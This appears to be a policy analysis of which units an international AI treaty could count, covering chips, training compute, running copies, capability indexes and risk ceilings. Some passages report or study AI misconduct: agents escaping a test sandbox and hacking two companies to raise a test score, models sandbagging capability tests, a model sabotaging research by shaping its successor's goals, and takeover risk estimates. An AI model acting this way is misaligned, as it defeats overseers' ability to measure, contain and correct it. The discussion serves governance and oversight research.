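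The limits match the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored. The earlier figures of a week and two years come from the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half of that speed:

*16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second*

*10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days*

*10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years*

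The result depends on using 8-bit arithmetic. The draft itself defines an H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed. At 16-bit speed, the same chips would need about 15 days and four years, respectively.

The 8-bit figures also give a sense of how far apart the proposed and existing thresholds are:

| Training compute | Rule | Consequence | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
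| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification, testing and risk reduction | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | Safety reporting | 200 years |

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as compute grows, but they cannot forecast from this what the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than was used to train existing models that seem safe to it. It still calls the limit a gamble that this much compute is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty begins. MIRI would prefer to limit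 capability directly, but does not propose this because a dangerous model would already exist by the time anyone could measure its capability.

That is a reasonable argument for a low number, but someone who accepted every step could defend 10²³ or 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁴.

### A warning sign

Mark Daley's August 2026 essay examines a much less demanding use of training compute, a declaration rule that would let the United States and China keep building larger models as long as they notified each other. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprises less damaging.

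The argument depends on the physical scale of frontier training. A large run takes so many chips and so much power and coordination that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley calls compute a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself." Similarly, a seismometer is useful for detecting a nuclear test even though it cannot show what the country plans to do with its weapons. If a rival starts a run ten times larger than any before, a government has good reason to ask questions, whatever the finished model can do.

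Daley says the warning must arrive while the other side can still respond, because detection comes too late once a developer has trained and copied a model. This requires monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. Both governments must also want the warning. If one of them expects a short lead to become a permanent advantage, it gains more from secrecy. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country can mobilize its chips.

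The argument is strongest for very large runs. At the speeds used above, a data center with 100,000 H100s would need about two months for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and satellites and power records would have a fair chance of showing that something big was under way. The same data center could finish a run of 10²⁶ in 12 days and one of 10²⁴ in less than three hours. Nobody watching from outside would notice three hours of training at a site that is busy all year with other work. MIRI concedes that 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ run, and says it gave this difference little weight when choosing its thresholds. A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore depend almost entirely on inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are doing, so it cannot replace a chip count. A warning system at 10²⁶ could work with much less access.

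### Limiting tests or reducing arsenals

Missiles, warheads and chips are stocks, so a government can count them, destroy a tenth and count again. A training run, by contrast, is an event that leaves behind a file of weights. A treaty can lower the permitted size of future runs, but it cannot undo past ones.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite, is a closer nuclear precedent for limits on training than START. It limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons to hinder the development of bigger warheads. Governments could have lowered that limit year by year to zero without dismantling any weapons. The paper's other precedents include START I and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Those treaties reduced existing stocks, and the limits on training include no equivalent reduction.

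The draft openly accepts this consequence. By its drafters' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because many of the weights are public and no government could recall them. On the day such a treaty took effect, the world's most capable models would be as capable as they were the day before. The treaty would limit future models, which may matter most to people who fear superintelligence, but it would not reduce existing capability.

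"Ten percent less training compute" is an ambiguous goal. If it means shrinking the largest permitted run by ten percent, the cut is smaller than the 30 percent error that the European Commission tolerates in compute estimates. A treaty with better records could reduce that error, but useful cuts would probably still have to be large, such as a halving or a tenfold reduction. A limit on the size of each run also doesn't limit the number of runs, so a company could train a hundred models just below it.

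Alternatively, the parties could give each country a yearly compute budget for all its training. A budget is easier to cut by ten percent, as governments do with emissions. But a country could use its whole budget on one enormous run, so the treaty would still need a limit on each run.

Limits on training are also quick to reverse if the chips stay in place. A government that left the treaty with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's maximum, in under two weeks, far less time than it takes to refill empty missile silos. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use existing AI, and they rely on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout.

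### What counts as one run

A nuclear test happens at a particular moment, but a developer builds a model in stages that can stretch over a year or more. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. The developer may then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Another model may have written some of the training data. A limit on the compute used in "a run" means little until the parties decide which stages to add together and whether to include the compute used to write training data.

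The European Commission has written the most detailed counting rules so far. In principle, developers add up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and everything the same developer does after the start of pre-training belongs to the same model. This stops a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. If it merges the weights of two models, it counts the training compute of both. California's law also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

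The Commission leaves safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches staff how to train more efficiently out of a model's training compute total. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then distills it into a smaller one with 5 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent. The smaller model would fall below the EU threshold, although much of its ability might come from a model trained with five times the threshold amount.

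A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not reach this level. But if one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, and neither company would normally have to notify anyone.

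MIRI's draft is much stricter about modifications. It would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the treaty. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, that limit is 2.5 percent of the original training compute, while the European rule would begin to apply at 33 percent. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, which had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. On these rounded estimates, the extra training took up to 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would probably have prohibited it.

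In other respects the draft is looser than the European rules. It defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude the compute another model uses to generate the training data. It also limits each round of further training without stating whether successive rounds are added together. A developer might argue that ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP each were all legal, although their total is nine times the limit. Inspectors, who must approve every run in advance, could refuse the second round, but they would have to rely on their own judgment because the treaty has no rule for this. The drafters could fix this by requiring a running total of training compute for each set of weights, to be passed on to whoever trains them next, much as New START recorded warheads missile by missile.

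## The case for limiting running copies or measured capability

A limit on training leaves existing models in use, and a limit on chips lets developers get as much as they can from the chips they have. Some researchers and executives would therefore limit something closer to the danger, such as how developers run their models or how capable those models are.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates their point that a limit on training compute does not control how people run a model afterwards. OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

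Efficiency is another reason. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who considers compute alone a poor guide to the pace of AI research, because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same compute.

### The pacing statements of 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among those who signed, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). It asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" in case a slowdown became necessary. It did not specify what the tools would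 measure. OpenAI endorsed the statement. The company said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on September 12. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow down now, mainly because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI. Under its three-step plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The agreement between companies might need the U.S. government to waive antitrust rules, according to ABC News'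 *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

Amodei therefore wants to limit the rate at which models become more capable. The outline of the plan gives no unit or number for this rate. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, so the plan does not necessarily imply a cap on chips or training compute.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, turned the plan into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Another would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching gains in safety, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get, as Lotz (2026) reports in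 *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. All of these proposals require a way to measure capability or the use of AI in research.

### Shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, published the most detailed set of numbers in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group spent about a week on these proposals for American regulation, calls them tentative, and offers most of its figures as examples. It proposes a temporary pause first, then a rule on either computing power or the models that companies use for research, and eventually a ceiling on risk.

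During the pause, companies might have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money but could not train anything. The group sees weaknesses in this, since companies could still prepare training data for later and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

The longer-lasting version would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. This would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

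Serving customers is an obvious use for chips freed by a slowdown, but it could become a loophole. An outside firm might use a company's model to write training data and then sell the data back to the company. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with wide access to the company would check that the customers were real. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviews with potential whistleblowers might be sufficient.

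The safety share poses a different problem, because a regulator can't reliably tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much research is both. The group would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with every competitor. But publication would discourage researchers from running safety experiments on a company's best and most secret methods, which most need study. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent, adjust the rules on what companies may keep secret, and only then raise the share to something like 25 percent. In its modeling, the group assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's computing power would.

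A treaty that capped the share of computing power a company uses to improve its models would allow a growing amount as the company's total grew, although a share is an appealing unit because it is easy to lower in steps. Suppose a company cuts that share from 50 percent to 5 percent, a tenfold reduction. If its total then grows 2.6 times a year, as the world's stock of AI computing power recently has, the 5 percent will be as large as the old half in less than two and a half years. Like a limit on training, this limit is quick to reverse because the chips stay in place.

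The group also criticizes its own proposal because a constant share would gain most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

These rules are for one government that can audit companies under its own laws. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so domestic limits could gain about a year at most. An agreement between the two countries might last much longer, but it would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor network traffic in data centers. The group thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

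### How many copies a data center can run

Five percent sounds small, but it may still pay for a great deal of research if AI does the work. The amount depends on how many copies of a model the chips can run at once:

*copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy*

One chip can run many copies of a model at once. Each time it reads some of the model's weights from memory, it can apply them to dozens of separate tasks, and each task advances by a token. The chip therefore produces many more tokens per second in total than any one copy does.

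A data center with 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens per second could run 2 million copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each (100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50), although this would leave the company no chips for experiments or training. Five percent of the chips could run 100,000 copies working on AI research around the clock.

The assumed speeds are realistic, if anything a little conservative. DeepSeek reported that its service produced 168 billion tokens on about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips in one day in February 2025. That is roughly 1,070 tokens per second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each chip was serving about 51 users at a time. Speeds are higher on newer chips and lower for larger models.

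| Case | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed speeds | 1,000 | 50 | 2 million |
| Assumed speeds after a threefold efficiency gain | 3,000 | 50 | 6 million |
| DeepSeek's service in February 2025 | 1,070 | 21 | 5.1 million |

A threefold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run three times as many copies, but a chip inventory would not show the change. Better software or a smaller model that does the same work could produce this gain. Hardware is also improving, and newer chips account for most of the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity that Epoch AI estimated in November 2026. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If governments switched off a tenth of this capacity and the rest kept growing at the estimated pace, the total would return to its original level in about 25 days, compared with 40 days for the chip count.

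A cap on running copies would still hold if chips became more efficient. Inspectors would then have to measure activity inside the data center, and they would need a definition of a copy. A company limited to a million copies could run each one faster to get more work from the same number. A limit on total tokens per second would prevent this, but a token from a large model may be worth many from a small one, so the parties would need to agree on a value for each model, much as START I did for each missile. They would also have to account for copies of the weights on chips elsewhere.

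The AI Futures Project does not propose such a cap. It wants to limit only the copies that do AI research inside the companies. Its 70 percent rule might even increase the total number of copies, because it pushes companies to sell more of their computing power.

### Waiting periods

A company could also keep its newest models out of that research. As an alternative to the compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

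The main reason for the rule is that it slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research, for example by training its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably get to use each model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to react. The group also thinks the rule might win over skeptics, because it would have little effect on companies unless AI can greatly speed up its own development, in which case it would slow them down a lot.

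Its weakness is that auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be desirable, but each one would give companies something to exploit.

Anthropic has since adopted a much shorter version. It will not use a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable for the first 14 days after training it, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but said even a limited delay would prevent a new model from immediately being used to develop the next one. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and Anthropic's safety practices, had found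 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

The statistician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days in total, and 90-day periods would add at most a year and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, since older models could continue the research in the meantime.

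A model's age has clear advantages as a unit, because days are a standard measure and a government could lengthen the wait in steps. The parties would mainly have to agree on when training ends, since developers often keep training a model after they start using it. But the difference in capability between two models nine months apart may be small in a slow year and large in a fast one.

### Perplexity as a common measure

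Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a more direct measure of capability, one that developers already record. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text:

*loss = the average, over all tokens in a test text, of −ln(probability that the model gave to the correct token)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use a model's loss, or the equivalent perplexity, to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond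 to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

The scale has a true zero, which represents perfect prediction, but percentage changes on it are hard to interpret. GPT-4 is 8 percent lower on the scale than GPT-3.5, and a model that did original mathematics is 16 percent lower than GPT-4.

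Comparing companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's into 1,300, and their models predict the whole passage equally well. If the first model has a loss of 0.91 per token, the second has a loss of 0.70. Two equally capable models would then be rated differently, one at the level of GPT-4 and the other at the edge of Pachocki's next window. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would fix this, as long as both companies used the same text.

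Developers do not currently measure loss on the same data. Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 that each company uses its own private code. Kaplan also objected that loss describes only pre-training, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a difference that arose after pre-training. Kaplan argued that if developers capped loss alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Pachocki had partly anticipated this objection by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements."

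### An index without a zero

One candidate for such a measurement is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The AI Futures Project would use it or something similar mainly to track progress, and the government would tighten the compute shares if the index rose too quickly. The group also mentions a stricter option, in which companies could use only models below a certain score for AI research, but it does not propose a general ban on models above that score.

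Epoch AI builds the index from a simple assumption. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should get half of the available marks. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Two models can be compared even if they have not taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. Chess ratings can similarly compare players who have never played each other.

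The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 100 to every capability and difficulty. They would also stay the same if it doubled all these numbers and halved the slopes. The test results therefore don't determine where zero is or how large a point is, and Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150.

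A treaty could not sensibly require a country to halve its capability on such a scale, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Half of GPT-5's score of 150 is 75, far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would have 50, and half of that would be 25, which equals 125 on the present scale and is only a little below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Celsius scale has the same problem, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

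Differences on the index have a meaning wherever zero is set. Twenty points is the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so governments could still write a schedule in points. They would have to accept that the same number of points may matter more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. They would also need to keep the index stable. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them and it has to be replaced. Each new benchmark may slightly change the scores of models that a treaty already covers.

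METR's time horizon avoids the problem of a missing zero because it is measured in time. METR gives models a set of tasks and measures how long human experts take to do them. It then fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of eight hours has a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take an expert about eight hours. Half of that horizon is four hours, and it would be the same length of time if METR measured it in minutes.

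But the time horizon applies only to certain tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and a model may do much worse at other kinds of work. It also depends on the success rate required. In METR's first report, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50 percent success rate but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent. The horizon also doesn't measure danger, since a model with twice the horizon may be able to do far more than twice the damage.

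A ten percent cut in the longest horizon would also be small. METR found in that report that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the cut would undo roughly one month of progress, and progress has sped up since the report.

### Models that score too low

Developers normally want their models to do well on tests. Under a limit on capability, a company would gain from a low score and might train its model to fail the tests that matter to the regulator. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might also hold back without instruction from the company if it recognizes a test, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests.

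The AI Futures Project suggests two checks for hidden capability. Auditors could train the model a little more on AI research tasks, rewarding success, and then retest it. A model that already has the skill but underperforms should improve quickly, whereas a model without the skill should improve more slowly. Auditors could also have AI systems read all of the company's research for signs that someone trained the model to underperform. The group thinks these checks would probably catch a company that did this. It would also include some private benchmarks in the index, so that developers could not prepare for every benchmark.

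Both checks require deep access, since an outsider who can only send questions to a model can't train it or read the records of its development. Companies might grant that access to a trusted auditor. A rival government would have a much harder time getting it, because it would reveal most of what makes the model valuable. MIRI's objection to capability limits also applies, since a model has to exist before auditors can test it, and by then somebody could copy its weights.

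### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project considers all of these quantities proxies for what it wants to limit, the risk of a catastrophe. If governments could run it well, the project would prefer a system in which several independent assessors estimate how much risk each company's work will create over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

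In the group's example, the transition from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group supposes that three companies are at the frontier and that regulation could lower the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a risk of about 0.94 percent per company-month compounds to 40 percent. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the same total risk would allow only about 0.6 percent per company per month.

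The group acknowledges that a 1 percent risk per month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's ceiling allows about 14,000 times that risk per hour, for a far worse outcome. Even so, the group thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below the ceiling during a period of very rapid change.

A risk ceiling rewards safety as well as slowness. A company could stay under the ceiling by using a less efficient but safer design, by spending more on monitoring, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. It could also train its next model if it had strong evidence that the model was safe. A limit on compute or on an index gives companies no credit for any of this.

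But the number would come from human judgment. METR's existing risk reports on AI companies contain no quantitative estimates, so assessors would first have to develop methods for making them. Companies would press the assessors to find low risks, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. The assessors might also neglect long-term safety research, which does little to lower the risk in any given month. The AI Futures Project concedes that compute shares are more robust in this respect. An auditor can use a company's records to check whether it spent 60 or 70 percent of its computing power on customers, but nobody can prove that an assessor's risk estimate of 1.2 percent should have been 0.8 percent.

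## The case that AI has no unit to count

Chips, training compute, running copies and capability scores all have flaws as units of account. Supporters of an agreement expect counting rules to address these flaws. Skeptics see a more fundamental mistake and doubt that a treaty can usefully count AI.

Critics of counting AI often conflate three claims: that AI offers nothing to count, that governments can count things like chips but the totals don't track harm, and that counting would work if rivals didn't cheat. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg argue both that AI has nothing a treaty could cap and that China would cheat. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie accept that governments can count chips but deny that the count measures danger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) draws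 on the last two claims, predicting that China will get around chip limits partly by smuggling chips and partly by needing fewer.

### One model, many uses

Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. They argue that applying the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI is a category error. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the industry behind it, including chip factories, engineers and electricity.

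Their best example is a single model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory." An inspector who found an extra warhead on a missile had found a more dangerous missile, but a company's chip count stays the same when it switches from legal work to hacking. A cap on chips therefore can't single out the dangerous work. A cap low enough to prevent a large hacking campaign also holds back medical research, and one high enough for the civilian economy leaves plenty of chips for an attack.

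Dodge and Hochberg list chip-hours, model weights, engineering talent and electricity generation as the things countries compete over, and write that none of them are "amenable to inspections or ceilings." This is too strong for electricity and chip-hours. Utilities already meter electricity, and the European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute to within 30 percent, which they can do from chip-hours.

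Weights and talent are much harder to cap. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who point out that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful general-purpose capability that its users can improve. But START I didn't cap the number of missile engineers either. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count", but adds that the computing resources behind it leave a footprint that monitors could measure.

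Something with civilian uses can still be counted. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists nationwide inventories of dual-use items among the challenges that nuclear and AI agreements are likely to share. Civilian uses do, however, increase what a country gives up under a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could scrap warheads without losing any hospitals or factories, whereas a country that gave up a tenth of its AI chips would lose some of the useful work they did. The category-error argument is more convincing as an explanation of that loss than as proof that inspectors would have nothing to count.

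### Skeptics who want to control chips

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea access to hardware, cloud computing, software and skilled workers, and to extend the controls to "the chips already in the wild." They also consider chipmaking tools one of the West's main sources of leverage. To enforce such rules, officials would have to know who buys chips, where the chips go and who rents time on them, which is much of what a treaty inventory would record. Dodge and Hochberg admit that smuggling and cloud services already offer ways to get around current controls.

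They could answer that denying chips is easier than counting them. A customs officer who stops a shipment doesn't need to know how many chips China already has, but a treaty cap means little without that total. Leaks also do more damage under a treaty. Suppose the United States has 5 million chips and China has 500,000. If China smuggles in another 200,000, the United States still has about seven times as many. If a treaty instead caps both countries at 500,000 and China hides 200,000 more, China ends up with 40 percent more chips than the United States.

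This is a serious argument against equal limits but a much weaker one against proportional limits. If both countries removed a tenth of their chips and China then hid 200,000, the United States would have 4.5 million and China 650,000, still almost a sevenfold American lead. But China would have little reason to sign a treaty that preserved such a lead. Under either kind of limit, the objection would now be about cheating and would no longer depend on AI having nothing to count.

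### Whether a rival would comply

According to Dodge and Hochberg, American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They also think China wants limits because it is behind, and would use a slowdown to catch up. They see an "essentially zero" likelihood that any treaty would really limit cutting-edge work in autocracies.

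Russia's record under New START doesn't fit that estimate well. Russia had met the treaty's limits by 2018, although it suspended its participation in 2023. The paper's main historical example, Germany's rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, also has little to do with units. A more accurate count would not have helped, because by the paper's own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty and lacked the will to respond.

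In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon find the same pattern in nuclear verification generally. Technology sometimes limited what inspectors could check, but the main obstacles were political, and they expect the same of AI. Daley gives an example from early 1963, when Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and Moscow offered three. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. Governments would have to make a similar judgment about hidden chips, even if inspectors counted the rest accurately.

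### How compute became the target

Gupta and Reddie, of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, raise a problem that would remain even if every government complied. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that AI's risks to national security rise with the compute used to train frontier large language models (LLMs).

They trace this belief back to the finding that language models improved predictably as developers increased compute, data and model size. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, who wrote on AI and national security, argued that compute gave the United States an unusually durable advantage because the production of advanced chips is concentrated and governments can restrict their export. Officials then began to define frontier AI by chip performance and training compute. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI cited the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear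 weapons, but it set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. In this account, the sound observation that frontier research requires large amounts of compute became the doubtful assumption that compute is what makes AI dangerous. The assumption suited agencies that already knew how to license and inspect goods.

The paper's evidence comes mainly from weapons. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. An H200 counts as one H100 by arithmetic speed, so about 224 Jetson Orins would reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s. The draft also counts only chips that are linked together, so thousands of drones with one computer each would never reach the threshold. The paper also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese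 origin for training a model to recognize radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such systems can help a cheap weapon destroy a very expensive one.

Small systems might also cause harm on a much larger scale. According to *Small models, big threats* (2026), an attacker who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little compute. The paper concedes that limits on compute could still restrict attacks that grow with the amount of compute used.

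Gupta and Reddie add a political objection. Officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so they had no test to apply when they changed the rules. The Trump administration rescinded the AI diffusion rule, citing mainly its burden on industry and its effect on diplomacy, and later allowed H200 sales to China. Similarly, if the parties to a treaty agreed on a number of chips but not on the purpose of that number, each revision could become a negotiation over industrial advantage.

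These examples are strong evidence against relying on a compute limit as a general defense against dangerous AI. They are much weaker evidence against a limit meant to prevent superintelligence, because we can infer little from a drone's targeting model about how much compute a far more capable general model would need. Small military systems would be hard to cover under any unit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that workable ways to verify AI agreements exist, but that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A treaty on large clusters would probably have to leave these devices out, as SALT I left out mobile missiles.

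Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds, but as "downstream instruments" that follow from evidence about harm. They would first define weaponization by what people intend to do with a system and what it can demonstrably do, then test systems on specific tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Each test would specify the hardware. If a dangerous task turned out to need only a cluster of mid-range chips, the U.S. Commerce Department would have to update its limits. The proposal is for American regulation. A secure computing facility within the National AI Research Resource, a federal program, would host companies' models, and a federal standards agency would run the tests. A rival government would be far less likely than these companies to hand over its best models for testing.

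Other researchers disagree about how much the gap between compute and harm matters. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some favor compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as poor proxies, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the last position, noting that training compute doesn't measure how people distribute and use a model. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a system that could pause AI development, calls compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

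### More than one limit

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, concludes more broadly from American export controls that "any single point of control will be circumvented." Smugglers can move chips through other countries, and developers such as DeepSeek can get more out of the chips they have. Chatham House adds that a country's success with AI increasingly depends on how quickly its businesses and institutions adopt it, often through smaller models that don't need the best chips.

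China never agreed to those export controls, so the comparison with a treaty is loose. A country that signed a treaty would have accepted inspections and would risk losing the agreement if inspectors caught it cheating. But it could still exploit a unit that measured only one part of AI. Both superpowers exploited a similar gap in SALT I, which counted launchers, by adding warheads.

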